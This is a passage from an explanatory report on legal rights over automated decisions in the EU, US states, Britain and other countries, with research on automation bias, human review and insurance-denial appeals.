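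The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a February draft for negotiations between governments, reproduces the Commission's reasoning. The Commission wanted greater legal certainty, and would require a company choosing between equally effective automated methods to use the less intrusive one. A reasonable argument for this is that the present test, read literally, might almost never allow an online lender to automate a small loan, although many borrowers want an answer within minutes. Borrowers would also keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

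*Assessment of the first draft*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, objects that the change would make automated decisions easier to justify where there is a contract. Employment, insurance, housing and credit all involve contracts, so the exception could cover many of the decisions the rule is meant to restrict. The comparison with "less intrusive" automated methods would also leave out a decision by a person, the alternative that Article 22 exists to protect. Osei could still ask for a human after a refusal, but the lender would no longer have to show why no human made the original decision.

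The February draft deleted the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22, and EDRi welcomed the deletion. On 21 October 2026 the governments agreed their negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents as a simplification of rules on data protection, privacy and reporting cyber incidents. The deletion is good evidence that the governments were leaning against the changes, but not proof that the October position leaves Article 22 untouched. The European Parliament must also agree before any change becomes law. For now the existing text remains in force, and the German authorities relied on it in their decision of 26 November.

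The package could also weaken the right to an explanation without changing Article 22, because that right depends on people asking for access to their data. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, and to lower the standard of proof for showing that a request is excessive. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's data protection authorities recommended reconsidering the lower standard. The February draft would instead require a company to show abusive intent, for example when someone offers to withdraw a request in return for money. EDRi wants the law to add that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive in itself, since people who don't know what data a company holds about them can hardly make a precise request.

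## Law in the United States and other countries

European law starts from a rule against decisions made without human involvement, but the United States has no such national rule. Its oldest relevant protection is the constitutional guarantee of due process, which forbids federal and state governments from taking away a person's life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The guarantee applies whether an official or a computer program makes the decision.

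### Notice and a hearing

A fair procedure usually means notice and a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop someone's welfare payments without first holding a hearing. Officials had to give their reasons, let the recipient answer in person and question witnesses, and have someone impartial decide. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that the government could end a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing, partly because disability decisions rested on doctors' written reports, which the Court considered fairly reliable. The case also introduced a test that weighs costs against the risk of mistakes, which Citron wanted courts to apply differently to software.

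That reasoning would help Anna Reyes if she lived in the United States, because her agency never used her doctor's report. But the Supreme Court has not settled whether someone applying for a benefit, rather than losing one, has "property" that due process protects, although most lower courts that have considered the question have held that they do. Ben Osei could not use due process against his lender, because due process binds only governments.

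### A secret score at sentencing

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a 2013 shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, which rated him a high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the risk assessment among his reasons for ruling out probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

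Loomis argued that he could not check the scores because the company kept its formula secret. He also objected that the scores described groups, not him, and that the program took his sex into account. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. It pointed out that the scores were based on his own answers and public records, which he could check. It also accepted the trial judge's statement that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

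The court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also include a warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies have found the program more likely to rate minority offenders as high risk. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so judges in Wisconsin can still use the scores.

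These limits are weak. A judge can nearly always name other reasons for a sentence, such as the seriousness of the crime, so nobody can tell from the record how much the score mattered. The warnings include no guidance on how far to discount the score. Loomis could not learn from checking the inputs whether the program had weighed them badly.

### Teachers who could not check their ratings

The Houston school district rated teachers by how much their students' test scores had improved compared with a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings and kept its method secret, and the district used low ratings as a reason to dismiss teachers. Several teachers and their union sued.

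In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their ratings were correct, and that even the district could not check them. Each rating also depended on the others, so correcting one teacher's data could change everyone else's rating, and the district did not rerun the calculation when it learned of a mistake. The judge accepted that the software company SAS could keep its trade secrets, but said the district would have to stop dismissing teachers on the basis of secret ratings if due process required more disclosure than the company would allow.

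The judge rejected the teachers' separate argument that the ratings were too irrational to use, because a government may use a crude measure if it has some reasonable connection to the government's purpose. The ruling only allowed the due process claim to go to trial, and the parties settled before trial. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over ratings they could not verify.

Loomis and the Houston teachers made similar complaints about secrecy, with opposite results. One explanation is that Loomis's judge could consider everything else about him, whereas a low rating could end a teacher's career more directly. Still, it is odd that the courts gave a teacher's job more protection from a secret formula than they gave a defendant's liberty.

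### Hours of care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for help with daily life. When a new formula cut many of these budgets, people who asked why learned that the formula was a trade secret. They sued, and a court ordered the state to disclose it. Experts then found that the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it collected for the formula because of errors, and had built the formula from the rest.

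In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of care arbitrarily. The state also had to explain budgets well enough for people to dispute them, and ensure that anyone who needed help with an appeal had a suitable representative. The requirement for representation is unusual, because most rights to appeal are designed for people who can manage alone. The case covered about 4,000 people, and in a settlement the state agreed to develop a new system.

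In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. From 2016, the nurses only asked a set list of questions, and an algorithm sorted people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who visited her could not explain the cut or change it. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was true but could reduce the person's hours. During litigation over the system, the state discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.

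A federal judge found in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016) that the state's letters had not properly explained the cuts. The case that stopped the algorithm, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), concerned public consultation. State law required the department to consult the public on new rules, but its announcement had not mentioned that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, and a trial judge struck down the rule in 2018. The state could then try again with a proper announcement, and it introduced a different assessment the next year.

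None of these courts held that a human had to decide. Dobbs had a nurse in her home, but this did not help her once the nurse could no longer set her hours. The successful claimants won because the state had not explained its decisions, could not show that its formula worked, or had not consulted the public. Each victory also changed the system for everyone it covered, which partly answers Huq's objection to rights that individuals exercise one at a time. But all the claimants needed lawyers, and some had gone without necessary care for years.

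### Colorado's second attempt

People's rights over decisions made by private companies depend on statutes. Federal law has long required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and it lets people dispute errors in their credit files. Osei could therefore find out that his debts counted against him and correct any errors in his file, but he could not demand that a person reconsider his application.

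In 2024 Colorado passed a much broader law that required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems, but the legislature postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that the replacement passed by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, and that the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the new Act omits the duty of reasonable care, impact assessments and compulsory risk-management programmes. Colorado therefore dropped most of the system-wide duties that Huq favours, while keeping the individual rights he distrusts.

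The new Act applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It covers a system whose output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The Act therefore still applies when an official makes the final choice. An organisation must post a notice before using such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has thirty days to describe the decision and the system's role in it.

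The person can then ask for inaccurate data to be corrected and for "meaningful human review". Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* defines this more fully than most laws do. The reviewer must:

- have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
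- have enough information to understand what the output is for, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

To meet this standard in Reyes's case, a reviewer would have to read her doctor's letter and know what her score measures and what the form left out. A reviewer who knew all this would have good reason to give the score little weight. The ban on defaulting to the output addresses automation bias directly, but it is hard to enforce because a reviewer who agrees with a score after careful thought reaches the same result as one who accepts it without thinking.

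The Act weakens the right by granting review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it does not define. A lender that expects to earn $60 on a small loan could argue that a review that costs $90 is unreasonable. People refused small loans, who may need the money most, would then have the weakest claim to a review. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) describes the right as available "in certain situations". It is also unclear how an agency that sells nothing should apply a commercial test, or whether the Act covers state agencies, since it applies to a "person doing business in Colorado".

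The Act exempts activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so an agency might argue that it does not cover a fraud detector like Michigan's. Hospitals and health insurers are largely exempt, except as employers. Tools used only to summarise evidence or draft text are also exempt. Suppose an official decides Reyes's claim after reading a language model's summary of the doctor's letter. If the summary leaves out her bad days, that omission may determine the outcome without the Act applying.

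### Rules, lobbying and a lawsuit

Colorado's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a first draft, appeared in August. Under the draft, an organisation could not explain a refusal just by citing its "internal standards or policies". If a score was a main reason for a decision, the organisation would have to disclose the score and the data behind it, for example by telling a tenant that a risk score of 82 out of 100 led to a larger deposit. The law firm Seyfarth expects the draft to make human review a staffed and documented process.

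A revised draft of 6 October presumes that an output materially influenced a decision if the output was about the person, the decision-maker looked at it and the decision agreed with it. The organisation can rebut this with evidence from the time, such as records showing that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A careful employee who reaches the same conclusion as an accurate program would trigger it every time.

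That is true, but only the organisation knows how its employee reached the decision. Without a presumption, a rejected applicant would have to prove how someone else reasoned. Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted a similar presumption for credit scores in the same month. The more serious drawback is paperwork, because a conscientious reviewer would have to record what they read for the review to count.

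Crenshaw also wants the rules to exclude programs that only apply fixed if-then criteria. The Act's definition appears to include these programs, because it covers any technology that uses computation on personal data to guide a decision, apart from listed exceptions such as calculators. Excluding them would leave the same gap as the EU's AI Act and could exempt a scheme like Robodebt.

The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, that gives an example of what a reason should contain. A rejected applicant can do little with the reason that an employer considered "employment information". If the employer says that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, the applicant can dispute the record, the requirement or the way the employer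 counted.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Someone whose request for review goes unanswered cannot sue under it, and an organisation will usually get sixty days to correct a violation before the state takes it to court. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The state is unlikely to take up an ordinary grievance because, according to Crenshaw, the department plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt.

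The attorney general cannot enforce the Act for now. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law, arguing among other things that its rules on discrimination violated free speech, and the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes an agreed court order that bars the state from acting on violations of the old law or its replacement that occur before the court rules on an injunction request from xAI, or within fourteen days after that ruling. xAI can file the request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules, and court records showed no request by mid-November. The new Act drops the duty that xAI mainly objected to, so the company may have to rewrite its complaint. Even so, organisations could ignore the Act for its first weeks or months without risking a penalty under it.

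### California's choice between opting out and appealing

California's privacy regulator has written its own rules, which also apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover only businesses above a certain size or with large data operations, so a benefits agency or a small landlord would not normally have to comply. They also exclude insurance.

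California's rules and Colorado's Act differ mainly in what triggers them. California's rules apply only if a system replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. They do not apply if an employee knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If a loan officer at Osei's lender weighed his score against his payslips, Colorado's Act would still apply but California's rules would not. California therefore gives businesses a reason to involve people from the start, whereas Colorado relies more on review afterwards.

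A business that automates the decision must explain beforehand how the system works, what kind of output it produces and what happens to people who opt out. It must then either let people opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, whichever the business prefers. Many businesses will presumably choose appeals, because only some of the people they refuse will appeal.

Under exceptions for employers and schools, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if its system only assesses applicants' ability to do a job or a course, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This is close to Huq's proposal, because evidence that the system works overrides a person's claim to human involvement. But the business is the first to judge whether its own system qualifies.

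People can also ask how the system used their information, what output it produced about them and how that output affected the decision. The privacy regulator and the state's attorney general enforce the rules.

### Denials that only a clinician may make

Several states have gone further in health insurance and barred machines from making certain decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or reduce care as medically unnecessary. Insurers may use software to help, but it must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgement, and Texas's forbids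 automated systems from making denials, even in part.

Most of these laws treat approvals and denials differently, so an insurer can let software approve a scan in seconds as long as a clinician makes any refusal. This keeps much of the speed of automation and uses human attention where a mistake would hurt a patient. If Reyes's agency followed the same principle, it could still automatically pay claims that score 0.70 or more, but an official would have to decide every claim below that. The agency would need more officials, or claimants would wait longer.

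State insurance laws do not apply to every health plan. Many large employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to handle the claims. These plans cover most Americans who have health insurance through a job, and federal law prevents states from regulating them as insurance. A clinician's involvement also doesn't guarantee that the clinician will read the file carefully. California requires the clinician to be competent in the medical issue but does not set a minimum time for reading the file.

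### Britain loosens the European rule

Britain kept the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions when it left the European Union. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. A company may now automate a significant decision on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including most of its own legitimate interests. But it must give people information about the decision and let them respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest the result.

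Osei's lender could therefore refuse him automatically without relying on any of the three European exceptions. The older, stricter approach still applies to sensitive data, such as information about health, race or religion. Reyes's agency uses data about her medical appointments, so it would need either her explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest.

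Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The statutory wording is a modest improvement because it makes clear that approval without real review does not count. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement are meaningful, and a government that wanted to help banks or its own departments could define the term broadly. British courts also no longer have to follow new rulings from the EU's Court of Justice, including its 2023 decision that a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

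Supporters of the change argue that people care more about safeguards than about which legal ground a company relies on, and someone who appeals will have much the same rights as before. But people who never appeal are worse off, because an institution in Britain usually no longer needs a specific justification before it refuses them automatically.

### Quebec, Brazil, China and Australia

Quebec's privacy legislation has covered automated decisions since September 2023. It doesn't ban them, and it applies even to minor ones. A company or public body that makes a decision entirely by automated means must tell the person so by the time it announces the result. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors behind it. The person must also have a chance to present observations to an employee in a position to review the decision.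 This would suit Reyes, because she could explain her bad days to someone able to help. But the law applies only if no human took part in the decision, so an official's signature might be enough to avoid it.

Brazil's data protection law of 2018 originally gave people the right to have a person review a solely automated decision. The government removed the requirement for a human reviewer before the law took effect, Congress restored it, and President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed it in 2019. Brazilians can still demand a review, along with clear information about the criteria and procedures used, but a company could in principle have another program carry it out. An automated review might catch a data error like Osei's, but it would not help someone who wants a human to answer for the decision.

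Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, comes closest to a right to resist. If an automated decision has a major influence on someone's rights and interests, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article doesn't say what must happen after a refusal, such as how soon a human has to decide. People can complain to regulators or sue, but the right is hard to use against the state because the courts answer to the ruling party.

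Australia will require much less, even after Robodebt. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. This rule covers more than Quebec's law because it includes programs that only assist an official. But Reyes could not learn from a privacy policy that a program had refused her claim, and the new requirement gives her no right to an explanation or a human review. She would have to rely on the ordinary right to appeal many government decisions to a tribunal, and *Pintarich* may complicate that appeal if no official ever made up their mind.

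The table compares the rules as they stand in December 2026, including those of Colorado, California and Australia that have yet to start.

| Place | Trigger | Notice | Explanation | Human review | Opt-out | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (due process) | Government takes liberty or property, by any method | Yes | Enough to dispute the decision | A hearing, before or after | No | Courts, when people sue |
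| Colorado | Output materially influences an important decision | Before use and after an adverse decision | Role of the system; more on request | On request, if commercially reasonable | No | Attorney general only |
| California (general rules) | System replaces or substantially replaces a human | Before use | On request | An appeal, if offered instead of an opt-out | Yes, unless an appeal or exception applies | Privacy regulator and attorney general |
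| California (health insurance) | Care refused as medically unnecessary | Yes, of the denial | Clinical reasons | A clinician must make the denial | Not needed for denials | Insurance regulators |
| European Union | Solely automated decision with significant effects | Yes | On request | On request, where automation is allowed | Prohibited unless an exception applies | Regulators and courts |
| United Kingdom | No meaningful human involvement, significant effects | Yes | Information about the decision | On request | No general right; stricter rules for sensitive data | Regulator and courts |
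| Quebec | Any solely automated decision | By the time of the decision | On request | Chance to address an employee who can review it | No | Regulator and courts |
| Brazil | Solely automated decision affecting a person's interests | No separate notice of each decision | On request | Review, but not necessarily by a human | No | Regulator and courts |
| China | Automated decision with a major influence on a person | General notice of data use | On request | No separate right | May refuse a solely automated decision | Regulators and courts |
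| Australia | Program makes or substantially helps make a significant decision | In the privacy policy, from 10 December 2026 | No individual right in the Privacy Act | Tribunal appeal for many government decisions | No | Privacy regulator; tribunals for appeals |

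## Whether human review changes decisions

Most of the laws described so far rely on a person to check the automated system. Colorado, for instance, forbids reviewers from defaulting to a system's output. Such rules help people only if reviewers sometimes change the result, and for good reasons. A reviewer can step in before a decision takes effect, as a human in the loop, or afterwards, when someone asks for a review.

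### Following the machine

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated both in 1999 with students who monitored the instruments of a simulated aircraft. When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments showed to be wrong, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time. An official would make the first kind of mistake by not opening Anna Reyes's file because nothing on the screen flagged it, and the second by signing "refuse" on the system's recommendation with her doctor's letter open on the desk.

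A low number of overrides is weak evidence of bias by itself, because reviewers may be following a machine that is right. Researchers therefore test how people respond to suggestions that are deliberately wrong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and about 45% among the most experienced.

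Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias in public decisions and did not find it. In "Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making" (2023), they asked people in the Netherlands to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew. Participants saw a prediction of each teacher's performance and other information that conflicted with it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 people in the first experiment followed the algorithm no more than the expert. Two larger experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

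The experiments measured whether people defer more to a machine than to a human adviser, so someone who accepted both without thinking would show no difference. The results are good evidence that people do not defer to computers more than to other people, but they do not show whether officials check the advice they receive.

### Following it when it fits

The same experiments tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits one's prejudices and ignoring it otherwise. The 904 participants in the second experiment were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. It again made no difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

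The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also have been more careful in a survey than they would be at work. By contrast, in an American experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, "Disparate Interactions" (2019), members of the public who saw a risk score raised their estimates of risk more for black defendants and lowered them more for white ones.

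Selective adherence is harder to detect than automation bias because it can look like good oversight. Suppose software recommends refusing 40 of 100 claimants from a majority group and 40 of 100 from a minority. Officials override 12 of the refusals in the majority group and 2 in the minority. The agency can report that its staff overrode 14 of 80 recommended refusals, or 17.5%, which suggests that they think for themselves. But 28 majority claimants and 38 minority claimants are now refused, when the software would have refused 40 from each group. The agency would have to compare override rates between groups to notice.

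### Language models as advisers

Language models give fluent advice with reasons, which could make their errors easier to spot or more convincing. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a course on using AI that included checking its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

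"Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial" (Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, 2026) found the same pattern in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong, and could ask an AI assistant for help. The researchers secretly controlled whether the assistant answered correctly. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher with a correct assistant than with none, and about 15 points lower with an incorrect one. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they were doing improved their scores, but wrong advice still lowered them.

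Bias in the advice also carries over into people's decisions. In "No Thoughts Just AI" (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time.

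The researchers in all three studies planted far more errors than a good current model would make. When a model makes fewer errors, fewer people are harmed, but reviewers also get less practice at finding errors and have less reason to look for them. An official who has seen 500 sound recommendations in a row will probably read the next one with little suspicion.

### Forty-one policies

In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some prohibited decisions based solely on automation, others stressed that officials must be free to override the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green concluded that all three approaches rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they do badly. People struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and their overrides often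 make decisions worse, as in the studies of bail judges and hiring managers.

Green's second objection is that human oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can defend a dubious tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and a court may accept that defence, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did when it allowed judges to use COMPAS. If something goes wrong, blame falls on the official who signed the decision, although managers chose the tool and set the official's workload. Agencies can therefore end up using a system that nobody would have approved without the promise of oversight.

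Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm suits the decision before using it, and to produce experimental evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the money and data to meet it. The drawback is that an agency that fails the test goes back to unaided officials, who may make more mistakes than the flawed tool did. Green's evidence is strongest against the assumption that any human can provide effective oversight. The hotline staff in Allegheny County did catch bad scores, but they had years of experience and could open the original records.

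### Measures that help

The best-supported improvement is to have people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked participants to decide whether defendants were guilty, and showed them a supposed AI's opinion either before or after they gave their own. Wrong opinions harmed participants' judgments more when they saw them first. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of making people think, including deciding first and having to wait for the machine's suggestion. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that helped most.

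Forming an opinion before seeing the machine's may make little difference when the machine is usually right. Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 adapted for diagnosis. Doctors who saw its opinion first scored 85%, those who wrote down their own first scored 82%, and those with ordinary reference materials scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could easily be chance. An agency could therefore ask its officials to decide first without giving up much of the benefit of good advice.

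However, an official who reads the whole of Reyes's file before seeing the 0.38 would lose most of the time the software was meant to save. The agency could limit this to a random share of cases, or to those where a mistake would do the most harm.

Extra paperwork can also discourage officials from overriding mistakes. In "Bias in the Loop" (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. When participants had to correct each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. An agency that requires a page of justification for overriding a decision but none for agreeing with it will get fewer overrides, including useful ones. To keep screeners alert, airports use software that inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. A benefits agency could similarly add a few files with known errors to each official's queue.

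### Doctors who signed in batches

American health insurers are a good test of both kinds of human involvement, because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and patients can appeal afterwards. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna met the review requirement. A program called PxDx compared the test or treatment on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. If they didn't match, the program sent the claim to a doctor for denial. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file, and one said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

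According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and disputed that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that the system was meant to speed up payment and that patients had already received the care.

The speed mattered because an ordinary medical denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, former executives told ProPublica, so paying a small bill was often cheaper than disputing it. The documents show that Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014. It expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. A real review of each file would have cost more than the denials saved. The legal requirement had therefore protected patients partly by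 making small denials expensive, and that protection ended once a doctor could meet the requirement, or appear to, with a click.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that in March 2025 a judge let part of the case continue but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough to support their claims for denied benefits. The judge allowed them to amend those claims. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). No court has yet decided whether spending 1.2 seconds on a claim counts as reviewing it.

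### Who appeals, and who wins

Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Appeal rates are similarly low in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance for older and disabled people, where plans often require approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, counts 4.1 million full or partial denials. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of them, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

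KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives figures for 2025. They cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so they do not show a trend from 2024. They also include Medicaid, which covers people with low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, where people buy their own insurance. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) found that patients hardly ever appealed when insurers denied bills they had submitted after treatment.

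| Type of insurance | Decisions counted | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | All requests before treatment | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2025 | Non-urgent requests, largest insurers | 12% | Not reported | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, 2025 | Non-urgent requests, largest insurers | 14% | Not reported | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, 2025 | Non-urgent requests, largest insurers | 18% | Not reported | 43% |
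| Marketplace plans, 2024 | Bills from doctors in the plan's network | 19% | Under 1% | About a third |

Success rates vary as much between companies as between markets. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2025, Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% of the denials it reconsidered and Centene more than 90%. A high rate may mean that the first decisions were bad, or that doctors left out documents and supplied them on appeal. Medicare Advantage insurers have a further reason to reverse denials, because any denial they uphold goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

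People who recall a denial report appealing far more often than insurers' figures suggest. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2025 Commonwealth Fund survey of 4,589 privately insured adults, found that 21% said an insurer had refused to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a relative, and about half of those had challenged the refusal. People probably remember the denials that mattered, while insurers also count denials for duplicate bills and missing forms. Those who did not appeal often thought it would make no difference, doubted they had the right or did not know whom to contact.

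Challenging a refusal also takes time. Among people who had challenged a refusal made before treatment and received an answer, nearly 80% had waited at least two weeks for it. In the same survey, 28% of those refused before treatment said a health problem got worse as a result.

### What a high success rate does not reveal

It is tempting to conclude from the Medicare Advantage figures that four denials in five were wrong. But patients and doctors choose which denials to appeal, and they presumably choose the ones they expect to win. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appeal, *s* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *u* the share of the remaining denials that would have been reversed if someone had appealed. Then the share of all denials that would not survive an appeal is

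*e* = *a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

For 2024 this gives *e* = 0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *u*, or 0.093 + 0.885 × *u*. The value of *e* depends mostly on *u*, which nobody reports. Out of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed 115 and won 93, but we don't know how many of the other 885 were wrong.

| If this share of unappealed denials was wrong | Wrong denials per 1,000 | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
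| None | 93 | 9% |
| 5% | 137 | 14% |
| 50% | 536 | 54% |
| As many as among the appealed ones | 807 | 81% |
| All | 978 | 98% |

The calculation is impossible for the 2025 figures because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received. An insurer that reports a success rate of zero may have had no appeals.

Reviewing a random sample of denials is the way to estimate the error rate for denials. For a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department, reviewers re-examined 250 requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had denied during one week of June 2019. They estimated that 13% of such denied requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. In 2019, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed. The two figures measure slightly different things, since people often submit new documents on appeal, but the gap is wide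 enough to show that the success rate of appeals is a poor estimate of the error rate for all denials.

Even if only 13% of the 4.1 million denials in 2024 were wrong, that would be about 530,000, more than the roughly 380,000 that insurers reversed, so some wrong denials would have stood. A denial upheld on appeal can also be wrong. In one case that ProPublica investigated, Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor with bone pain. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the record and found the test medically necessary.

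### The nH Predict lawsuit

The same mistake about success rates appears in the best-known lawsuit over an insurance algorithm. A UnitedHealth subsidiary, naviHealth, used the program nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to cut off payment, and that it has a 90% error rate, according to The Hospitalist. They base the 90% on the share of denials reversed after review, but their complaint also says that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. On those figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which would not show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong.

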